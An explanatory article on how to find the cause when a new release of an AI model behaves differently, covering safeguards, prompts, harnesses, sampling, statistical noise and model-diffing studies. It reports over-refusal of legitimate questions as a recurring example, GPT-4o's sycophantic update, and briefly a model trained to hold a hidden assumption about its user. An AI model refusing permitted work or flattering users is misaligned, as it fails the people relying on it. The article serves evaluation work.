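# Finding the Cause When a New AI Model Version Behaves Differently

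## What can change between two releases of a model

Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) continually revise their large language models, and users often notice that a revised model behaves differently. It may decline requests it used to answer, or make more mistakes in its code. Users may then conclude that the company tightened the safety training, rewrote the model's hidden instructions, or moved to cheaper hardware. Any of these can be the cause, but it is hard to tell which, because a provider seldom changes one thing at a time and outsiders seldom learn everything that changed.

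Here, a *release* is any change that a provider ships under a model or product name, even if the model itself stays the same. The definition is broad because the model is only one of several layers that affect the answer to a question.

### The layers that produce an answer

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Given the text so far, they determine a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Initial training sets the weights by having the model predict an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then adjusts them to shape how the model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. Developers first train the model on good example responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers,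 a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. *Safety training* is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. It adjusts the same weights as the rest of training, so developers can't simply remove it afterwards.

Unless the weights are public, only the provider can change them. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within about a year, and these updates often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. Outsiders may get a new version name and a paragraph of release notes, but not normally the list of adjustments.

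A model's name does not reliably show which version is running. A *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version of a model, while an *alias* is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots. A developer's forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a 2023 example from OpenAI in which "gpt-4-0314" was a snapshot and "gpt-4" pointed to the latest version. According to a 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview*, its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. Behavior under the same alias can change greatly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts how Kirgis and colleagues ran the same test on ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed by the second test. A name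 without a date is not always an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot.

*Safeguards* are filters and routing rules outside the weights that block or redirect some requests. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* distinguishes training a model to refuse harmful prompts from filtering its inputs and outputs after release, and developers may do both. A user who gets no answer may not be able to tell whether the training or a filter was responsible. Sometimes another model answers instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that the rules would catch some harmless requests.

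The provider can retune a model's safeguards at any time. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 without renaming it. A provider can also release one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as the same underlying model, with Fable open to everyone under strong safeguards and Mythos available by application to organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Outsiders know about these cases because Anthropic announced them.

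The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's message. Anthropic periodically updates the prompts of its Claude apps, but according to its *System prompts*, those updates do not reach the API, the interface through which developers' own programs call the model. The company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and does not publish the others. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat prompts. He also noted that Opus 4.7 arrived in the chat app with a revised prompt, so anyone who compared the two models there was also comparing two prompts.

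The *harness* is the software around the prompt that supplies tools, manages the model's memory of the session and runs the model in a loop. It can add far more text to the model's input than the user writes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what command-line coding programs send to the model. By default, Anthropic's program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool descriptions to the user's text, and OpenAI's Codex added an agent prompt of 21,335 characters. In these programs, a one-line moral question reaches the model after several pages about software engineering. Developers who use the API directly can keep the prompt and harness fixed because they write both, but app users cannot.

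*Sampling settings* govern how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The best known is *temperature*, written $T$. If the weights give token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so a low temperature favors whatever was already likely. Suppose, to simplify, that a reply can open in only two ways, with an answer (probability 0.6 at $T=1$) or with a refusal (0.4). At $T=0.5$ the refusal's share falls to 0.31, and as $T$ approaches zero it vanishes. The weights are identical throughout.

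*Reasoning effort* is a related setting that controls how much the model may think before it answers. API users can often choose such settings, but many people keep the defaults, and providers change those. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026, and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. People who had selected Extended got less thinking than they had asked for until OpenAI restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

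The last layer on this side is the *serving stack*, which is the hardware, numerical precision, compiled code and request routing used to run the weights. Providers and the cloud companies that host their models can change it at any time without notice. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model ID but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which may cause "minor differences" in behavior.

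Changes under the same model ID may be more than minor. Huang compared matched trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, run under the same ID. With thinking set to low, the model's thinking fell from 279 characters to none. With thinking off, one measure of bias roughly halved, while a second stayed the same to three decimal places. Over the same period, the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary dilemmas. Huang found no public notice of a change and could not determine which mechanism had changed.

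### The layer that produces the score

Producing a score such as a refusal rate requires, besides the model, a set of questions, a *grader* (the program, person or model that scores each answer) and test software that sends the questions and collects the replies. These parts belong to the evaluator, who can in principle see every change to them but can miss some in practice. The maintainers of a public test revise its questions, somebody updates a software library, and the grader is often a language model with its own releases.

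*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) models a grader's score as a weighted sum of its judgments on several criteria, plus a constant. If a new grader version changes only the constant, all scores shift by the same amount and the answers keep their order. If it changes the weights, some pairs of answers trade places, and no uniform correction will recover the old scores. When graders label refusals, the risk lies in partial answers. A reply that explains the general principle but withholds the quantities might count as help with one version and as a refusal with the next. Grading software can also have simpler faults, such as recording an empty reply or a timeout as a refusal.

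### What it means for one layer to be the cause

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator tests two versions of a model on 500 requests that sound dangerous but are legitimate, such as asking which household cleaners should never be mixed. Version A refuses 60 (12%) and Version B refuses 90 (18%). A journalist reports the result under a headline that blames the new safety training for making the model overcautious.

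That headline makes a causal claim, and a causal claim compares what happened with something that did not happen. The effect of a layer is the difference between what the evaluator observed and what the evaluator would have observed had that layer stayed as it was, with everything else changing just as it did. For the headline:

effect of the new safety training = 18% − (refusal rate of version B with the old safety training)

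Nobody in the story has measured the second term. If it is 12%, the headline is entirely right. If it is 17%, the safety training added one point and something else added five. If it is 20%, the new safety training made the model *less* cautious, and another change more than offset that. A change that came along with the suspected cause and could explain the difference instead is usually called a *confound*.

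The comparison of A with B cannot supply the missing number. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, treat a model's history as a chain of interventions, each of which turns one version $M_{t-1}$ into the next, $M_t$. Let $B$ be any behavioral measure, such as a refusal rate. The difference between the first version and the last is then the sum of the steps:

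$$B(M_T) - B(M_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1}) \right]$$

An outsider who tests the old and new releases can measure only the total change in behavior. Infinitely many combinations of effects from the individual steps between the releases could add up to that total, including ones in which the suspected step changed the behavior in the opposite direction.

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical medical model that correctly urges users to seek immediate help in 85% of emergencies. Fine-tuning on medical knowledge (further training on a narrow subject) raises the figure to 90%. A new prompt for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. Someone who knew about the fine-tuning but saw only the first and last figures would naturally blame the fine-tuning for the drop, even though it had improved the model's responses.

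Even in a complete list of changes, each change may not have a fixed effect, because its effect can depend on the others. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Working out how much each interacting change contributed requires experiments that swap one component at a time.

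Developers can also have trouble separating the effects of several changes to their own products. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort (from March 4), a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning (from March 26) and a new line in the system prompt (from April 16). Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, and their combined effect looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The API was unaffected. Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, even though the company had full access to its own records.

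As for the invented model, a rise from 12% to 18% is compatible with all of the following, and with several of them at once:

- Chance. The same model can answer the same question differently on another day, and whether 30 extra refusals are too many for luck is a matter for a statistical test.
- A different test. The grader got stricter about half-answers, or someone replaced some of the 500 requests.
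- A different model. An alias had moved on between the two runs, or a fallback model took some of the requests.
- A stricter filter in front of version B, which stops requests before the weights come into play.
- A new system prompt or harness. An instruction to keep replies short, for example, could turn a careful explanation into a brief no.
- Changed settings. A lower default effort might leave the model too little room to work out that an alarming request is harmless.
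- Some change in the serving stack that nobody announced.
- Training with another purpose. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model after less than a week. The company had meant to improve the length of responses, and its monitoring picked up an increase in content flags.
- The new safety training, as the headline has it.

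## Stating exactly which behavior changed, and compared with what

An evaluator cannot check any of these explanations against a complaint as loose as "it got worse." The complaint first has to become a claim that a test could prove wrong. Such a claim names a behavior, a population of prompts, two configurations and the smallest change that would matter. For the invented model, it might read:

> Through the API, with no system prompt and default settings, version B refuses legitimate questions that sound dangerous at least 3 percentage points more often than version A.

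The behavior here is refusal, which is narrower than "overcautious." An overcautious model might refuse outright, leave out the useful part of an answer, or add too many warnings, and a new version can do more of one and less of another. The evaluator has to pick one and write down what counts, including how to score partial answers, before reading any replies. Otherwise the definition tends to shift to fit the replies.

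The 500 requests are only a sample of the questions the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it also depends on which questions were chosen for the benchmark. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's questions but not for the wider set. A claim about "these 500 requests" is easier to establish than one about "questions that sound dangerous," but usually less interesting.

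A configuration is everything on the model's side of the test, including the model ID, system prompt, harness, settings and date. Someone who remembers the chat app in spring and tries the API in autumn is comparing configurations that differ in several ways. If the evaluator writes out both configurations in full, readers can see what differed besides the model version.

The 3-point threshold is a judgment that depends on how the model is used. A company that answers a million customer questions a month might care about a half-point change, which affects 5,000 of them, while a casual user would never notice it. It is best to set the threshold before seeing any results, because almost any difference can look important afterwards.

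### A formal definition

Ciaperoni and colleagues put the same idea formally. With $B(M_t)$ as the behavioral metric for version $M_t$, a *behavioral shift* occurs at step $t$ if

$$\left| B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1}) \right| > \varepsilon_B$$

where the threshold $\varepsilon_B$ depends on the metric and the application. In their hypothetical medical model, they set it at 10 points. By that standard, the 5-point gain from fine-tuning was not a shift, but the 70-point drop after the new prompt was.

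The researchers also produced a shift in a real model by fine-tuning a small open model, with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice. They then gave it 93 prompts that described emergencies. The original model had urged immediate care in 29% of its replies. After the fine-tuning, the rate fell by more than the 10-point threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 29 points. The interval excludes zero but includes falls slightly smaller than the threshold, so the evidence that the rate fell is stronger than the evidence that it fell by enough to matter. As a placebo, the researchers fine-tuned another copy in the same way on correct advice, and its rate did not change significantly. This suggests that the bad advice caused the fall, rather than fine-tuning itself.

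Detecting a shift does not explain it, and Ciaperoni and colleagues set ten requirements for an explanation. An outsider with API access can meet some of them:

- use the same prompts and measures for both versions;
- check that the finding survives paraphrased prompts and repeated runs;
- show that the proposed difference accompanies the behavior, at least as far as inputs and outputs reveal it;
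- state which parts of the explanation rest on correlation and which on experiments.

The other six depend at least partly on the provider. A placebo requires another trained version of the model, and finding when the change began requires the versions in between. Linking the change to training data requires the provider's records. Only someone with the weights can locate the change in particular layers, confirm the location by altering those layers, or correct the change there. An outsider can at most find the kinds of prompts where the change appears, vary those prompts to test a hypothesis about it, and counteract it with a system prompt or a filter.

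### What a model can do and what it does

Anyone claiming that a model changed also has to specify whether its *capability* or its *behavior* changed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish the two on the grounds that a model that has a capability may not display it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that capabilities come from the initial training, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it mainly changes behavior. On this view, a model that suddenly seems worse has probably kept its capabilities and changed its behavior. The distinction is less clear today, because developers also use post-training to improve reasoning and coding, but a test result still means something different for a claim about capability than for a claim about behavior.

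Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a viral study, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou used OpenAI's API to send the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A longer version, *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024, covers seven kinds of task. The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4's accuracy on questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" fell, in the first version, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, and they took the figures as confirmation.

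All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with factors below 30 so that a model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always "composite." GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when a model appeared to reason, it typically listed the divisors it needed to check and then answered without dividing by any of them.

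A little algebra shows what went wrong. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability $g$, and a share $\pi$ of the test numbers are prime. Its expected accuracy is

$$\pi g + (1-\pi)(1-g)$$

If every number in the test is prime ($\pi = 1$), accuracy equals $g$, the rate at which the model answers "prime", so the test doesn't measure arithmetic ability. If half the numbers are prime, a model that is only guessing scores 50% on average whatever the value of $g$, so a change in its default guess no longer looks like a change in ability.

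Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and GPT-4's scores became 84% in March and 51% in June. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model that always answered "composite" would get about 51%. The March score is too high for guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the snapshots were equally bad. The choice of composites may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor tested only composites with no factor below 30, which make up about one in twenty of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. A model that recognized even numbers and multiples of five, and called nearly everything else prime, would do well on ordinary composites but badly on theirs. Which snapshot was better therefore depends on which numbers are tested.

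Other results in the study depended just as much on the choice of metric or prompt. All of the following are for the same two snapshots of GPT-4:

| What Chen and colleagues measured | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Accuracy at counting "happy numbers," without a request to reason step by step | 27.0% | 32.0% |
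| The same task, with that request | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Multi-step factual questions answered correctly through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

The June snapshot had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when the testers submitted the replies unedited. The first version of the study counted only programs that ran as delivered, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it never checked whether the code was correct. The later version also scored the code with the extra text removed, and by that measure the June snapshot did better than the March one. With the search agent, the March snapshot had the formatting problem, because it sometimes found the right answer but did not present it in the form the agent's software expected.

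The happy-number rows show a different problem. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually leads to 1. June did slightly better than March when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, but asking for it raised March's score by 56.6 points and June's by only 3.2. On the prime questions, the June snapshot of GPT-4 answered only yes or no when asked to think step by step, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. An old prompt had stopped eliciting the reasoning, which is a change in behavior. To show a loss of capability, an evaluator would have to try other ways of getting the June snapshot to write out its steps. One prompt that restored the old score would refute the claim that the capability was lost. If many reasonable prompts failed, the claim would gain support, though another might still work.

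Much of what Chen and colleagues claimed stands. The snapshots differed greatly, and by more than chance variation. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, the answers to 2.8% of the questions changed between two runs of the March snapshot, and 7.0% changed between two runs of the June snapshot. Between March and June, 27% changed. GPT-4 also followed some simple formatting instructions far less often in June. The study does not show that GPT-4 had lost abilities, still less that OpenAI had weakened it on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting deliberate weakening. The study also does not establish why GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions. The researchers thought the June snapshot probably had a stronger "safety layer", but they compared two whole snapshots and could not isolate the effect of such a layer.

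As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a user with a carefully tuned prompt suffers much the same whether the model has lost an ability or only needs a new prompt to show it. The distinction still matters for finding the cause and for knowing whether a new prompt might fix the problem.

### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

An evaluator has to suspect a change before describing it precisely, but a release can change in ways that nobody suspects. To look for such changes, the evaluator can send a broad set of prompts to both versions and have a language model compare the replies and propose differences. Researchers call this *model diffing*. The proposed differences are hypotheses, so the evaluator then has to test them on prompts that weren't used to find them.

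In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected each version's replies to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "version A gives shorter answers." The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each pair of replies, a grader decided which reply showed the behavior more strongly, or that neither did. The grader received the replies in random order and was not told which version the hypothesis favored.

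They gave each hypothesis two scores. Its *frequency* is the share of pairs in which the grader found a difference of the proposed kind, and its *accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the difference pointed to the expected version. Combining the two into a single score can make very different results look the same. On one such measure, a difference that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the expected version ties with one that appears in every pair and points to the expected version 55% of the time. An evaluator worried about rare harmful replies would want to know which of these differences they had found.

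The fresh prompts are necessary because a search through many possible differences will turn some up by chance. Suppose two versions are identical, and an evaluator compares 20 pairs of their replies on 200 unrelated traits, such as length, warnings or the use of lists. By chance, one version will show more of a given trait in at least 15 of the 20 pairs about 4% of the time, so roughly eight of the 200 traits will look like real differences. All eight will pass if the evaluator tests them on the same pairs, but on 20 new pairs, each has only about a 2% chance of reaching 15 again for the same version.

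Language models that propose patterns often make this mistake. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behavior of a single model, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. In several existing methods, the language model reports whatever patterns it judges to be real, without a statistical test. The researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, was between 0.4 and nearly 1, depending on the method. When they kept half of the queries for testing the proposals and corrected for the number of patterns tested, the rate fell to around their target of 0.1. However, the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average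 for the same number of queries.

A difference between two models must be tested on prompts that were not used to find it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, split their data by prompt rather than by reply. Two replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so testing a difference on one reply after finding it in the other would partly reuse the same evidence. To see whether their procedure could find a known change, they secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They tried 36 personas, with four runs each, using prompts about subjects other than the persona. In every run, at least one of the differences that passed the test described the persona.

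Open-ended comparison has also found changes in a commercial model that its developer had not announced. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview from September 2025. Google had announced in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* (Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues, 2025) that the preview would follow instructions better, give shorter answers and improve at translation, audio and images. The comparison showed that the preview also used more tables and mathematical notation, which Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting. Tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies, and equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, from 5.2% to 11.1%. A program that expects plain text might fail on such replies, much as the code tests did with GPT-4, even though a person reading them might not mind.

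Conventional tests miss some side effects. Pope and colleagues made ten edits to a Llama model's weights, each rewriting a single fact. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. Standard yes-or-no questions about the model's values and personality showed almost no change, but in longer replies the edited model repeatedly turned to the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and presented entertainers as political figures.

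A hypothesis passes if it helps a grader tell the versions apart on new prompts, which doesn't make it an explanation. A long description can pass because one clause is accurate. The result also depends on the prompts. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed, while about 10 of the 50 from prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements did. An evaluator with only the personality prompts would have reported, correctly but misleadingly, that the test found no side effects.

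Kempf and colleagues ran into the same limit with a Gemma model. In an earlier project, some of them had helped train it to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They looked for the assumption with the language-model method and with a second method, which runs the replies through a separate model and compares the internal features they activate. Neither method found the assumption, though both showed that the trained model wrote shorter, less detailed replies and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. These differences were real, but they were a side effect of the training. When the researchers reexamined the 1,000 prompts, they found that few could have drawn out the assumption, and that even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. Prompts chosen to test for it, such as requests for advice on what to wear, would have had a better chance of revealing it.

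People with access to more than the replies can also compare the versions' internal workings and raw scores. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the scores two versions give to every possible next token and collects the tokens whose scores change most. These changes can hint at what the fine-tuning was for, even on unrelated text and when the replies look the same. Other methods compare the features that the versions use internally, but these methods can also raise false alarms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such a method may report a feature as new when fine-tuning has only changed how the model represents it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) accordingly treats its own comparison of internal features as a first step that needs rigorous validation with other methods.

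## Measuring how much an unchanged model varies

Once the claim is precise, the evaluator should compare version A with itself before comparing it with B. In a *null test*, the evaluator draws two independent samples from the same unchanged system, using the same questions, settings and grader. The true difference between them is zero, so any difference that appears comes from noise or from a fault in the test software, such as a bug that drops some replies from the second sample. A 3-point gap between A and B means little if two samples from A often differ by 3 points. Running the null test first can also expose software faults before anyone has a result to defend.

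The evaluator should compare the totals and also count the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose version A refuses 60 of the 500 requests in one run and 64 in the next. As many as 68 requests may have changed outcome between those runs, 36 from answered to refused and 32 from refused to answered. Each change is equally likely to go in either direction, so 68 changes typically leave a net difference of about √68, or eight refusals (1.6 percentage points). A single null test can show almost no net difference by luck, so the number of changes is a steadier guide to how noisy the test is.

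### Four sources of noise

The measured difference between two versions is uncertain for four reasons. A different set of questions might have given a different result. The model picks its tokens at random, so it might have replied differently to the same questions. The grader might have labeled the same reply differently. The state of the machines that ran the test may have changed between sessions.

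If both versions answer the same questions, a simple model of the variance of the measured difference $\hat D$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{nk} + \frac{2\sigma_g^2}{nkj} + \frac{2\sigma_m^2}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $k$ the number of replies each version gives to each question, $j$ the number of times the grader scores each reply, and $m$ the number of separate sessions for each version. The variances in the numerators measure how much the true change differs from question to question ($\sigma_d^2$), how much replies to one question vary ($\sigma_s^2$), how much the grader's labels for one reply vary ($\sigma_g^2$), and how much a whole session shifts the result ($\sigma_m^2$). The last three terms are doubled because each version adds its own noise.

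A null test measures only part of this. The first term is zero because an unchanged model has no true change on any question. If the two samples run back to back on the same server, the last term is also close to zero, so the test will understate the noise in a comparison between a run from March and a run from June. Spreading the null test over several days captures some of that noise.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals, the middle terms are easy to estimate. If the model refuses a question with probability $p$, one reply has variance $p(1-p)$ and two replies disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the variance is half the disagreement rate. In the invented null test, 68 of 500 labels changed (13.6%), so the replies and grader together have a variance of 0.068. If the grader then scores the first set of replies again and changes 8 labels (1.6%), the grader accounts for 0.008 of that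 variance and the model for the remaining 0.060.

The first term requires an assumption about how B differs from A. Suppose B is 40 points likelier to refuse 15% of the questions and treats the rest as before. That produces the 6-point average rise, and $\sigma_d^2$ is about 0.02. With the machines set aside for the moment, the formula gives these standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference):

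| Test | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| 500 questions, one reply each, graded once | 1.77 |
| The same, with a grader that never wavers | 1.67 |
| 500 questions, four replies each | 1.04 |
| 2,000 questions, one reply each | 0.88 |

A perfect grader would hardly reduce the error. The last two tests use the same number of replies, but the one with more questions is more precise because $n$ is in the denominator of the first three terms, while $k$ is in the denominator of only two. Even unlimited repeats on the same 500 questions would leave an error of 0.63 points. Repeats can still be the better choice, because a new question has to be written and checked, while a repeat takes only another call to the model. In this example, repeats stop being worthwhile at around seven replies per question, where the noise they reduce has fallen to the level of the noise they can't reduce. An evaluator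 whose claim covers only these 500 questions can drop the first term, and repeats are then as good as new questions.

A better grader is worth the money when regrading changes many labels. If regrading had changed 50 labels instead of 8, the grader would have accounted for most of the noise in the null test. Scoring each reply several times averages out this inconsistency. It doesn't remove errors the grader makes every time, but those cancel in the comparison if they affect both versions equally.

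Adding questions or repeats does not reduce the last term. If each session shifts a version's refusal rate by a typical 1 point, the error in the 2,000-question test rises from 0.88 to 1.67 points, nearly as large as the error with the original 500 questions. To reduce this error, testers can run more sessions or alternate between the two versions within the same session, so that whatever affects one is likely to affect the other.

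### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Setting the temperature to zero often does not eliminate $\sigma_s^2$. The software then always picks the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes its token scores from an enormous number of such sums.

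*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, reports that the operations that produce a model's replies almost never add numbers in whatever order a graphics chip's cores finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time. The paper therefore rejects the popular explanation that an unchanged model's replies vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

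The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles together. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time. When a batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different scores because of other people's traffic.

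The differences are tiny, but they can tip a near-tie between two tokens and so redirect the rest of the reply.

Thinking Machines measured this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City." After the company replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

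This was a strong test of the explanation, since changing only the order of addition removed all the variation. The fix slows the server down. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only whoever runs the server can apply the fix, so an evaluator who reaches a model through a company's API cannot use it to remove the variation. The 80 distinct texts also do not mean 80 different scores. A grader would accept either "Queens" or "New York City", for example, because Queens is in New York City.

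Later work found that replies can vary even when no requests share a batch. Many servers save the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This saves a lot of computation for agents, because they resend their growing transcript at every step, but it also changes how the server groups its sums. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests with 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, sent one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. Switching it on changed the course of 37% of the tasks for one small Qwen model with 16-bit weights, and 83% when the weights were compressed to four bits.

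The saved state also carries over from one run to the next. With the serving program's default settings, two runs of the four-bit model differed on 20% to 29% of the tasks, depending on task order. When the researchers restored the saved state before each run, the differences disappeared. An evaluator who runs a null test straight after the first sample may therefore be comparing a server that has not processed the questions with one that has. On a set of school mathematics problems, though, answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, and the researchers detected no net change in accuracy.

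*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes. The variation from numerical noise was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In a refusal test, the requests most likely to switch between refusal and compliance are therefore those where the model has a substantial probability of doing either.

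Temperature zero can exaggerate small differences between versions. Suppose the first token determines whether a model answers or refuses a request, and version A answers with probability 0.51 and version B with probability 0.49. The two versions behave almost identically at ordinary settings, but at temperature zero A nearly always answers and B nearly always refuses, so a 2-point change in probability looks like a complete reversal. Sampling several replies at the temperature users get would show how small the change is.

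### Agents vary more, and so do their machines

An agent makes many model calls per task, and each call can change what it does next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, while many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

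Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effects of other changes with the effect of a rerun. On the 45 hardest tasks of the same benchmark, rerunning an unchanged agent changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median. Replacing the model changed 26%, about twice as many.

Liu and Han's results also show how a single run can mislead. They ran one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, through three harnesses on 445 easier tasks. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one harness trailed another by 3.4 points, a significant gap on a standard test. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. They calculated that with 445 tasks, one run on each side detects a true difference of about 5 points four times in five. With 45 tasks, it detects a difference of 13 points only about half the time.

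An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Agents install packages, compile code and run tests, so the memory and time available to them can affect whether they succeed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing setup alone can shift scores by more than the margins between the top models on a leaderboard.

Gian Segato, who wrote the article, kept the model, harness and tasks the same and compared six setups that allowed different amounts of memory and processing power. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has agents work at a computer's command line and recommends an amount of each resource for every task. The strictest setup enforced the recommendation as a hard limit, so even a brief spike in memory use killed the agent's work. The most generous had no limit. From the strictest setup to the most generous,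 the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

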